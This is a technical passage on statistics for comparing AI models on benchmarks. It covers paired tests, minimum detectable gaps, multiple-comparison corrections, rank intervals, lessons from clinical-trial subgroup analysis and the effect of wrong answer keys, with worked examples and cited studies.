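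Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided exact test, which doesn't double the probability and would give 0.032 here. This is reasonable for compression, where they only want to know whether the model got worse. To use the same test on two rival models, someone would have to decide before seeing the results that only a lead for A matters.

The choice of method matters less than the table suggests, because the result is so close to the line that a single item can move it across. If B had missed one of the five items that only A missed, the split would be 14 to 4, and every version of McNemar's test would give a p-value below 0.05. If A had missed one of the 14 that only A got right, it would be 13 to 5, and every version would give a p-value above 0.05. One wrong entry in the answer key could do either. A reader should conclude that A is probably better in this category, that the evidence is moderate,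 and that the true lead could be anywhere from negligible to nearly 30 points. That description doesn't change between 0.041 and 0.064. (It also assumes that the reader was interested in this category from the start, and didn't pick it out of the 20 for its large gap.)

The interval itself may be inaccurate, since Bowyer and colleagues found that normal-approximation intervals are also unreliable for comparing two models on small sets of items. Its lower limit of 1 point is too close to zero to be strong evidence that the models differ.

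### The smallest gap a category can reliably find

Before comparing two models, an evaluator can ask how large the true gap between them would have to be for the test to detect it. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when the true gap is a given size. The minimum detectable gap is the smallest true gap at which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%.

Take 60 items with 30% discordant. If the models are equally good, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{0.3/60}$, or 7.1 points, so an observed gap has to reach about 14 points to be significant. A true gap of 14 points isn't enough, because the observed gap would fall short of it about half the time. The true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a normal variable exceeds its mean minus 0.84 standard deviations 80% of the time. This gives

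$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{7.85\,d}{\delta_{\min}^2}.$$

For this category, the minimum detectable gap is about 20 points. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 940 items. The formula omits the small $\delta^2$ term from the variance, so it slightly overestimates the minimum detectable gap when that gap is large.

*Maya a1* (2026) compared two versions of a decision model on 951 items, 26.6% of which were discordant. It reports a minimum detectable gap of 4.7 points, which matches the formula. The discordant items split 215 to 38, so the observed gap was 18.6 points, well above that minimum.

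| Items in the category | 10% discordant | 20% discordant | 30% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | none | 28 points |
| 60 | none | 16 points | 20 points |
| 150 | 7 points | 10 points | 13 points |
| 500 | 4 points | 6 points | 7 points |
| 1,200 | 3 points | 4 points | 4 points |

"None" means that the gap required by the formula is larger than the discordant share, which is impossible. Two models that differ on 10% of items can't be more than 10 points apart. With 60 items, they would have about six discordant ones, and the exact test would give a significant result only if the same model got all six right (p = 0.031). Five discordant items would be too few, since even a five-to-zero split gives p = 0.063.

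In *PolyRoute*, Khan and K S (2026) built a benchmark of 322 customer-support messages in 12 languages, with 21 to 30 messages in each. They use a stricter 1% significance level and estimate that the full set can distinguish the best systems if their scores differ by at least about 4 points. For a single language with 26 messages, 25% of them discordant, the 1% version of the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of about 34 points, which is again more than the largest possible gap, here 25 points. The benchmark can rank many of its systems overall but not within a single language.

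The discordant share is the only quantity an evaluator has to guess in advance. Wang compared many pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the item difference is about $p(1-p)$ for models with similar accuracy $p$. Since $\delta$ is small for such pairs, the discordant share is roughly the same, which gives 25% at an accuracy of 50%, 19% at 75% and 9% at 90%. Models that succeeded and failed independently would disagree twice as often. The invented pair disagrees on 32% of items, more than Wang's rule predicts. Two versions of one model usually disagree less. Most of the compressed models that Kübler and colleagues tested differed from the original on 3% to 13% of items.

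A gap of a given size is harder to detect when the two models disagree on more items. In a 60-item category, a model leads by 10 points if it alone is right on 6 items and the other model alone is right on none, or if those counts are 18 and 12. The 6 to 0 split is much better evidence of a real difference.

### What low power does to published gaps

If A's true lead is exactly the 15 points observed, a new set of 60 items would give a significant result only about 54% of the time, so a nonsignificant result on the new set would be weak evidence against the original finding.

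Low power also exaggerates the gaps that reach significance, so a reader who sees only the significant gaps from small categories will overestimate the differences between models. Suppose a category has 60 items, one model is right and the other wrong on 30% of them, and the true gap is 5 points. A significance test will detect that gap about one time in ten, and each time the observed gap will be at least 14 points, nearly three times the true one.

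Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, measured a similar instability on the 900 long-video questions in the Video-MME benchmark. Most of the comparisons were between methods of choosing the eight video frames a model sees. On a subset of 200 questions, three of four gaps were larger than on the full 900, by a factor of up to 3.8, and one changed sign. Lin had used those 200 questions during development, so tuning may explain part of this. But chance alone can also reverse a gap's sign, since 35.8% of 20,000 random 200-question subsets reversed the sign of the effect found on all 900. The minimum detectable gap with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points, while papers in this field typically report gains of 1 to 5 points from a few hundred questions.

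A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. To show that they are close, an evaluator has to choose a margin, such as 5 points, and rule out larger true gaps in both directions. A standard equivalence test does this at the 5% level by checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. One of Lin's frame-selection methods passed this test on the full 900 questions, with a gain of 1.2 points. A category of 60 items can't pass it if exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the items, because even equal scores would only rule out gaps larger than about 12 points. At that rate of disagreement, passing with a 5-point margin takes at least 325 items.

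### What repeated runs add to a comparison

Some items are discordant only because a model happened to fail on that run. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same model with identical settings at temperature zero, 1.3% of the items changed between right and wrong. The effect is much larger at ordinary temperatures. Wang found that run-to-run variation usually contributes more to the variance of a paired difference than the choice of items does.

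Averaging several runs of each item therefore helps a comparison more than it helps a single score. Miller's formula for the minimum detectable gap with $K$ runs of each model is

$$\delta_{\min} = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + (\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2)/K}{n}},$$

where $\omega^2$ is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two models' chances of success, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their average run-to-run variances. Suppose that each model's chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5 with the other's. Then $\omega^2$ is 1/12 and each $\sigma^2$ is 1/6. With 60 items, the minimum detectable gap falls from 23 points with one run to 12 points with ten. Unlimited runs would only bring it down to about 10. (Miller's own version of this example uses 1/9 for $\omega^2$, where a correlation of 0.5 gives 1/12, so its detectable gaps are slightly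 too large.)

Wang gives figures for typical models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. An unpaired comparison needs an observed gap of at least 11 points to be significant. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaged runs reduces it to between 2 and 4.

McNemar's test requires each item to be scored 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to scores averaged over several runs, which can be values like 0.7. The evaluator can instead compute the standard error from the item-by-item differences, or use a permutation test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend for such scores. A permutation test swaps the two models' scores on a random set of items, repeats this many times, and counts how often the resulting gap is at least as large as the real one.

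### Whether A's lead is larger here than elsewhere

Showing that A specializes in law requires comparing its lead over B in law with its lead in other categories. Suppose the invented category is law, and A also leads B in medicine, another category of 60 items, by 12 discordant items to 7. A's lead is 15 points in law (mid-p = 0.041) and 8.3 points in medicine (mid-p = 0.26). A significant lead in law and a nonsignificant one in medicine don't show that law is A's specialty, because neither mid-p value measures the evidence for the 6.7-point difference between the leads.

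The two categories contain different items, so the errors in the two gaps are independent and their variances add:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{law}}^2 + \text{SE}_{\text{medicine}}^2} = \sqrt{7.0^2 + 7.2^2} = 10.0 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for the difference between the leads runs from −13 to 26 points, so these results are compatible with a larger lead in medicine than in law.

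When two categories have the same size and the same share of discordant items, the difference between a model's leads in them has twice the variance of a single lead. Detecting that difference therefore takes twice as many items in each category as detecting a single lead of the same size. If 30% of items are discordant, the smallest difference detectable with 60 items in each category is 28 points. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 1,900 items in each.

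Comparing law with the rest of the benchmark requires fewer items. The other 1,140 items give a precise estimate of A's lead elsewhere, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 60 items in law. The minimum detectable difference is 20.3 points, only slightly more than the 19.8 for the gap in law alone. But the difference between A's two leads is usually smaller than the gap in law. If A leads by 15 points in law and by 5 points on everything else, the difference is 10 points, with an interval from about −4 to 24. A category would need around 250 items, in a benchmark of 5,000, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that large.

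### Getting the order right with 50 or 100 items

Many users only want to know which of two models is more likely to be better, and can tolerate an occasional wrong answer. This is a much weaker standard than statistical significance, which is why studies of very small benchmarks can report encouraging results.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied methods that select a few items from a large benchmark to save time and money. Using published results for hundreds of models, they checked whether a small subset of items ranked each pair of models in the same order as the full benchmark. They grouped the pairs by their gap on the full benchmark, in steps of half a point. The minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which the subset matches the full benchmark's order at least 80% of the time.

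The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro over 100 trials. The last column is the minimum detectable gap from the significance formula, with 30% of items discordant.

| Items | Random subset | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks | Gap for 80% power at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 points | 4.1 points | 5.2 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 4.4 points | 3.7 points | 3.7 points | 15 points |

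The MDAD is so much smaller because it only requires the observed gap to have the right sign. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors, not 2.80. When 30% of items are discordant, 0.84 standard errors is 6.5 points for 50 items and 4.6 points for 100, very close to what Yauney and colleagues measured for random subsets. The two measures therefore describe the same amount of noise and differ only in the standard the observed gap must meet. An 80% chance of picking the better model may be enough for a company choosing between two similarly priced ones, but a published claim that one model is better needs to meet the stricter standard.

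Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks use earlier models' results to select test items. Anchor Points groups items on which those models' confidence rises and falls together, then picks the most central item in each group. tinyBenchmarks fits a statistical model of the items to the earlier results, then groups the items and picks central ones. At the smallest sizes, Anchor Points does clearly better than random choice, but with 10 items from MMLU-Pro it still can't consistently rank models less than 3.5 points apart. The advantage disappears at around 250 items on MMLU-Pro and two other large benchmarks, and at 200 on GPQA, which has only 448 items. With 500 items from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test, tinyBenchmarks and random choice both have an MDAD of 2 points.

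Models of the same size often score too close together for any of these methods to tell them apart. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, and no method could reliably order such pairs with 25 items.

These figures mostly describe agreement with the full benchmark, which is closer to benchmark accuracy than to generalized accuracy. Yauney and colleagues also selected items separately within each MMLU-Pro subject and checked the order against other items from that subject. The MDAD rose by an average of 1.2 points for random subsets and 0.4 points for Anchor Points. Selection can reduce the number of items an evaluator has to run in a big category, but it doesn't help when the category has only 60 items, because it needs a large pool.

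## What chance produces when many categories are compared

The tests described so far assume that the reader chose the category before seeing the results. But many people scan a breakdown for the largest gap and then ask whether it is significant.

### Two equally good models in 20 categories

Suppose A and B are equally good in all 20 categories of the invented benchmark, with 60 items in each and 30% of them discordant. A test at the 5% level gives a false finding in any one category 5% of the time. The categories contain different items, so the tests are independent, and the chance of at least one false finding is

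$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64.$$

(At the mid-p test's average false positive rate of 3.7%, the chance is still 53%.)

The false findings can also look impressive. Each gap has a standard error of 7.1 points. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$, then all 20 gaps stay within $z$ standard errors of zero half the time when

$$(2\Phi(z) - 1)^{20} = 0.5,$$

which gives $z = 2.12$. The largest gap therefore has a median of 2.12 × 7.1, or about 15 points, which is A's lead in law. If a reader noticed law only because it had the largest gap, two equally good models would produce something at least as striking about half the time.

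A single model's scores also vary across categories by chance. If A's true accuracy were 75% in every category, its highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 21 percentage points on average, and someone would probably describe the lowest-scoring category as a weakness.

Comparing more models requires more tests. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models, which form six pairs. At least one pair showed a significant difference in 19% of 2,000 simulations. Six independent tests would give 26%, but false positives tend to occur together in pairs that share a model. Comparing six models in 20 categories takes 300 tests, and about 15 of them will be significant by chance if all the models are equally good.

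### Why the most striking category overstates the gap

A category usually reaches the top of the list through some mixture of a real difference and luck, and only the real difference will reappear on new items. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the size of the effect for AI systems that try several changes and keep the best-scoring one. The same formula works for categories. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the observed gaps and $h$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, the largest observed gap overstates the true one by an average of

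$$(1-h)\,s\,\kappa_K,$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables (1.87 for 20 categories). Suppose A's true leads vary from category to category with a standard deviation of 5 points. Adding sampling error of 7.1 points makes $s$ about 8.7, and $h$ is one third. The largest observed lead will be about 16 points above the average lead, but only about 5 of those points are real.

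The same thing happens when readers look for the best model within a category. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much of the top score on a leaderboard is due to luck. They repeatedly drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, ranked the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled the result to the full benchmark's size. Their results for 81 models on LiveBench, a general benchmark, include three categories. A "leading tier" is a group of top models whose order can't be determined from the data.

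| LiveBench tasks | Number of tasks | Top score | After correction | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three categories together | 318 | 77.6% | 77.4% | 1 |
| Language | 140 | 69.8% | 67.9% | 4 |
| Coding | 128 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 2 |
| Instruction following | 50 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

One model clearly leads overall, but the 50 instruction-following tasks can't separate the top 19 models. Xu and colleagues checked the correction by picking winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the average discrepancy for the winner was 2.4 points before correction and 0.7 after. They caution that the method can overcorrect when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise.

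Small categories are especially likely to have the highest or lowest score in a breakdown, because their scores vary more by chance. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% in every category, and a benchmark has ten categories of 200 items and ten of 30. A small category will have the lowest score more than nine times in ten, and a small category will usually have the highest score too. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, has 19 subtypes, several with 21 items or fewer. It treats the order of the subtypes as exploratory and bases its conclusions on five larger groups of at least 56 items each, which seems sensible.

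### One overall test

Before looking for the categories that stand out, an evaluator can test whether A's lead varies at all. Let $\hat\delta_c$ be the observed gap in category $c$, and $\bar\delta$ the average gap, weighting each category by $1/\text{SE}_c^2$. The test statistic is

$$Q = \sum_c \frac{(\hat\delta_c - \bar\delta)^2}{\text{SE}_c^2}.$$

If A's true lead is the same in all 20 categories, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 19 degrees of freedom and exceeds 30.1 only 5% of the time. With 60 items per category, 30% of them discordant, $Q$ exceeds 30.1 when the observed gaps have a standard deviation of at least 8.9 points. Chance alone produces a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

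Suppose A's 20 observed gaps average 5 points and have a standard deviation of 9.9. Then $Q$ is about 37 (p = 0.007), so A's true lead probably varies across categories. The test doesn't identify which categories are responsible. It also has limited power, because A's true leads would need a standard deviation of almost 8 points for an 80% chance of detection. And it limits false findings in individual categories only when A's true lead is the same in all of them. If A's true lead is exceptional in cybersecurity, the overall test may well be significant, and the other 19 categories can still produce false findings. Tests of individual categories therefore need their own correction.

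### Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The table continues the same invented results. The p-values are from the mid-p test of whether A and B differ in each category.

| Category | Only A right | Only B right | Gap | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 17 | 2 | +25 | 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Chemistry | 15 | 3 | +20 | 0.0044 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
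| History | 16 | 4 | +20 | 0.0072 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| Law | 14 | 5 | +15 | 0.041 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| Physics | 5 | 13 | −13 | 0.064 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |
| 15 others | | | −7 to +10 | above 0.1 | | |

Without correction, four categories are significant.

Holm's correction, from 1979, limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first one above its limit. Here, the p-value for cybersecurity is below its limit and the one for chemistry is above, so cybersecurity is the only finding. The correction works whether or not the tests are independent.

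The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, from 1995, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. It compares the $i$-th smallest p-value with $i \times 0.05/20$. The evaluator finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that category and every category with a smaller p-value. This gives three findings: cybersecurity, chemistry and history. The guarantee holds for independent tests, so it covers categories with separate items, but it applies only to the average share of false findings. A particular list of three can easily include a false one.

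The law result is not significant after either correction. But if a buyer had decided in advance to test only law, there would be just one test, and the p-value of 0.041 would need no correction.

These corrections reduce statistical power. Holm's first limit raises the minimum detectable gap in a 60-item category from 20 points to 27, when the largest possible gap is 30. Restoring the original power would take nearly twice as many items. *ProactBench* (2026) applied both procedures to 36 correlations between benchmark scores, using results from only 16 models. In one group of six correlations, three were significant without correction, three under Benjamini-Hochberg, and none under Holm. With larger samples, the loss of power is often smaller. When Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction and three did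 under Holm.

The result also depends on which tests the evaluator includes in the correction. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), a study of a test for sycophancy, one finding is statistically significant after Holm's correction if only the main hypotheses are counted, but not if every comparison in the paper is. The paper uses the narrower set because the wider one includes replications and robustness checks. That is defensible, but readers can trust the choice more if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results. It is a mistake to count only the comparisons that look interesting. *evalci* (2026) avoids this when it compares nine models on MMLU, correcting for all 36 pairs although it highlights only the eight between neighbors in the ranking.

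### Simultaneous intervals and intervals for ranks

Widening all 20 intervals from 1.96 to 3.02 standard errors on either side makes them simultaneous, meaning that all 20 contain their true gaps at least 95% of the time. They therefore remain valid even for a category that the reader singles out after seeing the results. The interval for law, originally 1 to 29 points, becomes −6 to 36 points and now includes zero, while the widened interval for cybersecurity, 5 to 45 points, still excludes it.

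Ranks need intervals too, and they are often wide. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every pair of models in both directions and apply Holm's correction. A model's best plausible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. Its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. They applied this to 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject. In 27 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could plausibly rank in the top three. (They used a strict 1.5% error level for this, so the usual 5% might leave fewer such subjects.)

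The main intervals guarantee 95% coverage for each model separately. Someone who picks a model because it ranks first needs simultaneous intervals, which are wider because they correct for all 210 directional comparisons. The guarantee also fails if people keep checking a leaderboard while results come in. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid under repeated checking.

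The same approach can rank one model's categories. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses Tukey's method, a standard correction for comparing many averages. With 20 categories of 60 items and scores around 75%, the method can rank one category above another only if they differ by at least about 28 points. With so few items, it is very hard to establish which category is A's weakest.

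### Categories found by searching the results

In the cases so far, the categories were fixed in advance and the results affected only which ones were chosen. Some methods also use the results to define the categories, which allows many more comparisons than appear in the final list.

*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a benchmark's items and propose ways to group them. The program keeps the grouping that makes each model's results most consistent within groups and separates the models most, then splits the groups again. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were one point apart overall, but Claude led by 19.1 points (81.0% to 61.9%) in a group on anatomical structure. Those percentages are consistent with 17 and 13 right answers out of 21, but also with 85 and 65 out of 105. With 21 items, the difference would not be significant even if Claude got every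 item right that GPT-5.4 did (exact p = 0.125). With 105, it would be significant as a single comparison, but this was the largest gap found in a search for large gaps.

Testing groups on held-out items can help show whether their differences are due to chance. Chen and colleagues built their groups on 1,500 items per benchmark and tested them on another 1,500. A model's weak groups ranked in a similar order, from worst to least bad, on the new items, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 1.00. When they removed a rule that favors groups of similar size, the average correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.55, as expected if small groups give unstable scores.

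Chen and colleagues also tested EvalTree (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method that groups items by the skill they require and flags groups where accuracy is significantly below a threshold. On MMLU-Pro its correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.80, and on another benchmark one was −0.87. Each correlation may involve only a few groups, and Chen and colleagues were comparing a rival method with their own.

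Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for the number of groups tested, but in their held-out check, accuracy on new items from the flagged groups was generally below the threshold. A list of weaknesses may be right on the whole even if the order within it is mostly noise.

Holding out half the items in a small category makes it hard to confirm any but large gaps. With 30 items left for confirmation, the minimum detectable gap is 28 points. A better plan is to explore with the existing items and write new ones only for the category that stands out. This requires only one confirmatory test, so no correction for multiple comparisons is needed, and about 240 new items would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points.

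### What clinical trials learned about subgroups

Medical researchers have faced the same problem for decades, because doctors want to know whether a treatment works for patients like theirs. The best-known warning comes from ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin in more than 17,000 heart-attack patients. *Current misconception 3* gives the results by astrological sign:

| Birth sign | Deaths with aspirin | Deaths with placebo |
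|---|---|---|
| Libra or Gemini | 150 | 147 |
| All other signs | 654 | 869 |
| All patients | 804 | 1,016 |

Aspirin seemed useless for Libras and Geminis, while among Capricorns it seemed to halve the death rate. A rough test of whether the effect differs between Libra or Gemini and the other ten signs gives a p-value of about 0.02. This p-value is misleadingly low because the two signs were picked after seeing the results, and there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of 12. Testing for a difference between groups isn't enough when the same data suggested the groups.

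The opposite mistake is to treat a nonsignificant result in a small subgroup as proof of no effect. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin after minor strokes that included only 179 women and seemed to show no benefit for them. US regulators approved the treatment for men only and didn't extend the approval to women until 1998.

Researchers responded with criteria for judging subgroup claims. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* lists eleven, including whether the researchers specified the hypothesis and its direction in advance, tested only a few hypotheses, and showed with a test that the effect differs between subgroups, and whether other studies agree. In a later aspirin trial, *Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding*, the drug seemed to halve the risk of one type of stroke in people aged 85 and over,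 and the 95% interval just excluded no effect. The researchers discounted this result because it was based on 38 strokes and the test for a difference between subgroups gave p = 0.15. But *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* reviewed 379 cancer trials and rated most of their claims of subgroup differences as having low or very low credibility.

The comparison between drug trials and AI evaluations has limits. A drug that works often works about equally well in most patients, so the overall result is a good first guess for any subgroup. Two AI models may have had quite different training in law or chemistry, so real differences between categories are more plausible. New test items also cost much less than new patients, so evaluators have less excuse for publishing an unconfirmed finding.

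### When strict correction hides a harm

A safety team could object that correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms, which lead to some extra testing, but makes it easier to miss a harm that may then reach the public. Suppose each of 20 categories has 60 requests, and the old and new versions of a model differ in whether they comply with 30% of them. If the new version complies with harmful requests 20 percentage points more often in one category, an uncorrected test would detect the change about 80% of the time, but a test at Holm's first limit would detect it only about 42% of the time.

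This objection is right for a screen. The team could flag every category that looks worse with a one-sided p-value below 0.20, which would catch the 20-point change 98% of the time. If nothing had changed, this threshold would flag about four categories by mistake. The team can then retest the flagged categories on new requests, applying Holm's correction only to those four or five tests. About 90 new requests per category would give an 80% chance of confirming a 20-point change.

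Strict correction is right when people will act on a result without retesting it, such as a published claim that one model is more dangerous than another in a particular category. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a list of leads for further work, where a few false leads do little harm.

A strict correction also makes it easier for a developer to report that no category got significantly worse. With five serious types of harm, Holm's first limit is 0.01. Adding 15 categories that nobody is worried about lowers it to 0.0025, which makes a real problem more likely to go unreported. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the list of categories before the test and correcting for the serious harms separately.

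## How wrong labels shrink, widen or reverse a gap

The calculations so far assume the answer key is correct. Where an entry is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses a point, and a model that gives the same wrong answer gains one. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives an example with eight pictures from a chihuahua dataset collected automatically from the web. Half of them show muffins, so a classifier that tells every dog from every muffin has a true accuracy of 100% but scores 50%.

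Errors like these can shrink the gap between two models, widen it, or put the wrong model ahead, depending on which items are mislabeled and which wrong answers are scored as correct.

### When both models face the same error rates

Two numbers describe how often the scoring is right. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct responses that it marks as correct, and specificity is the share of truly incorrect responses that it marks as incorrect. A model with true accuracy $p$ gets credit for most of its correct responses and a few of its incorrect ones, so its observed accuracy $q$ is

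$$q = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$q = (1-\text{specificity}) + Jp, \qquad J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

$J$ is 1 for perfect scoring and 0 for scoring that carries no information. If A and B face the same sensitivity and specificity, the first term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

$$q_A - q_B = J\,(p_A - p_B).$$

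Suppose A and B have true accuracies of 75% and 60% in the invented category, 20% of the keys are wrong, and an incorrect response has a 10% chance of matching a wrong key. A correct response gets credit only where the key is right, so sensitivity is 80%. An incorrect response gets credit 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the time, so specificity is 98% and $J$ is 0.78. A scores 60.5% and B scores 48.8%. Each score is more than 11 points too low, but the gap shrinks by only 3.3 points, from 15 to 11.7.

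| Keys that are wrong | $J$ | Observed gap if the true gap is 15 points | Items needed, relative to a perfect key ($1/J^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.945 | 14.2 | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 0.89 | 13.4 | 1.3 times |
| 20% | 0.78 | 11.7 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 0.67 | 10.1 | 2.2 times |

The 10% chance of a match is about right for multiple-choice questions with ten options. In a true-or-false test, every incorrect response to a wrongly keyed item matches the key, so if 20% of the keys are wrong, $J$ is 0.60 and the observed gap is 9 points. At the same error rate, $J$ is 0.73 for a four-option test if incorrect answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, and 0.80 for a free-response test where accidental matches almost never happen.

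The last column follows from the formula for the minimum detectable gap, in which the number of items is proportional to $d/\delta^2$. If scoring errors multiply the gap $\delta$ by $J$ and leave the discordant share $d$ the same, the evaluator needs $1/J^2$ times as many items. But scoring errors usually change $d$ as well. In the invented category, 20% wrong keys would lower it from 32% to about 27%, because two models that give different answers are often both marked wrong when the key is wrong. The evaluator then needs only about 1.4 times as many items. If instead the key is perfect but a careless grader misjudges 11% of all responses, independently for each model, $J$ is again 0.78. But the discordant share rises to 39% because the grading errors make many more items discordant, so the evaluator needs twice as many items.

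### Whether the better model stays ahead

If $J$ is the same for both models and greater than zero, the model with the higher true accuracy also has the higher expected score. (With few items it can still come out behind by chance, and a smaller gap makes this more likely.) Toner and Storkey prove a version of this result for labels with $c$ possible values. If a share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other values, then

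$$\text{observed error rate} = \text{true error rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{c\,\eta}{c-1}\right) + \eta.$$

The factor in brackets, $J$, stays positive as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong in a true-or-false test, or fewer than three quarters in a four-option test. Toner and Storkey trained a neural network on images of handwritten digits with 36% of the labels scrambled in this way, and its true and observed accuracies followed the predicted straight line almost exactly.

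The paper also proves that no other kind of label error has this guarantee for every dataset and every set of models. In one of its experiments, 42% of the labels were wrong in a consistent pattern, with one class mistaken for another. Among decision trees of different depths, the one with the highest observed accuracy had a true accuracy 18% below the best available.

Rankings can still hold without a guarantee. When Toner and Storkey trained neural networks on the same data, the true and observed accuracies peaked at nearly the same time. Across ten datasets and six training methods, using noisy labels to choose when to stop training worked about as well as using clean ones in 93% of cases. But these tests compared successive stages of one network. Two models from different developers can differ in many more ways, including which wrong answers they tend to give.

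Errors that are more common on some items than on others are still harmless to the ranking, by another of Toner and Storkey's results, if wrong labels go equally often to each other value and the models' mistakes are uncorrelated with where the errors fall. Benchmarks may well violate this second condition, because the people who write answer keys also find hard items hard. Suppose that both models get all of the easy items right, which make up 60% of a category. On the hard items, A gets 50% right and B gets 12.5%, so their true accuracies are 80% and 65%. Now let 20% of all the keys be wrong, with no accidental matches:

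| Where the wrong keys fall | A's score | B's score | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only on easy items | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Evenly on all items | 64% | 52% | 12 points |
| Only on hard items | 70% | 62.5% | 7.5 points |

The share of wrong keys is the same in every row, but the gap in the last row is half the true gap. The formula with a single $J$ applies only to the middle row.

Wrong keys also account for a larger share of a strong model's apparent mistakes than of a weak model's. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they account for almost half of the apparent mistakes of a model with a true accuracy of 95%, but only about 7% of those of a model with a true accuracy of 60%. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of labels in image benchmarks, suggests for this reason that correcting labels may matter most for strong models.

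### Categories with different error rates

Many breakdowns compare categories with one another, and the keys may be much better in some than in others. Take a model with a true accuracy of 80% in two categories, one with 5% of its keys wrong and the other with 30%. With the same 10% chance of a match, its expected scores are

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 76.1\%,$$

$$0.70 \times 0.80 + 0.30 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 56.6\%.$$

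A developer would see a weakness of almost 20 points in a model that is equally good at both.

Differences of this size exist in real data. RVL-CDIP is a standard collection of 400,000 scanned documents for testing whether a program can identify a document's type. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that 1.5% of resume labels and 31.3% of letter labels were wrong.

Comparing two models within each category removes much of the problem, but not all of it, because the same faulty answer keys lower both scores. If A truly leads B by 15 points in both of the invented categories, the expected observed leads are 14.2 and 10.1 points, and A appears to specialize slightly in the category with the cleaner key. If A's true lead is 15 points in the clean category and 20 in the noisy one, the expected observed leads are 14.2 and 13.4, so the larger true lead appears smaller.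 This kind of error is therefore less likely to invalidate a claim that A beats B in a category than a claim that A's lead there is unusually large.

### Errors that favor one model's answers

So far, wrong keys have rewarded both models' mistakes at the same rate. To drop that assumption, let $e$ be the share of wrong keys, $a_r$ and $b_r$ the models' accuracies on the items with right keys, and $m_A$ and $m_B$ the shares of wrong keys that their responses match. If every item has exactly one correct answer, then whatever the pattern of errors,

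$$q_A - q_B = (1-e)(a_r - b_r) + e\,(m_A - m_B).$$

On wrongly keyed items, the observed gap measures how much more often one model matches the wrong keys than the other does. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong, and model A matches 30% of those while model B matches 10%. If both models have a true accuracy of 60% on correctly and wrongly keyed items alike, A scores 54% and B scores 50%, a four-point gap caused entirely by the wrong keys. If B's true accuracy is instead 63%, it scores 52.4%, which is still below A's score even though B is more accurate.

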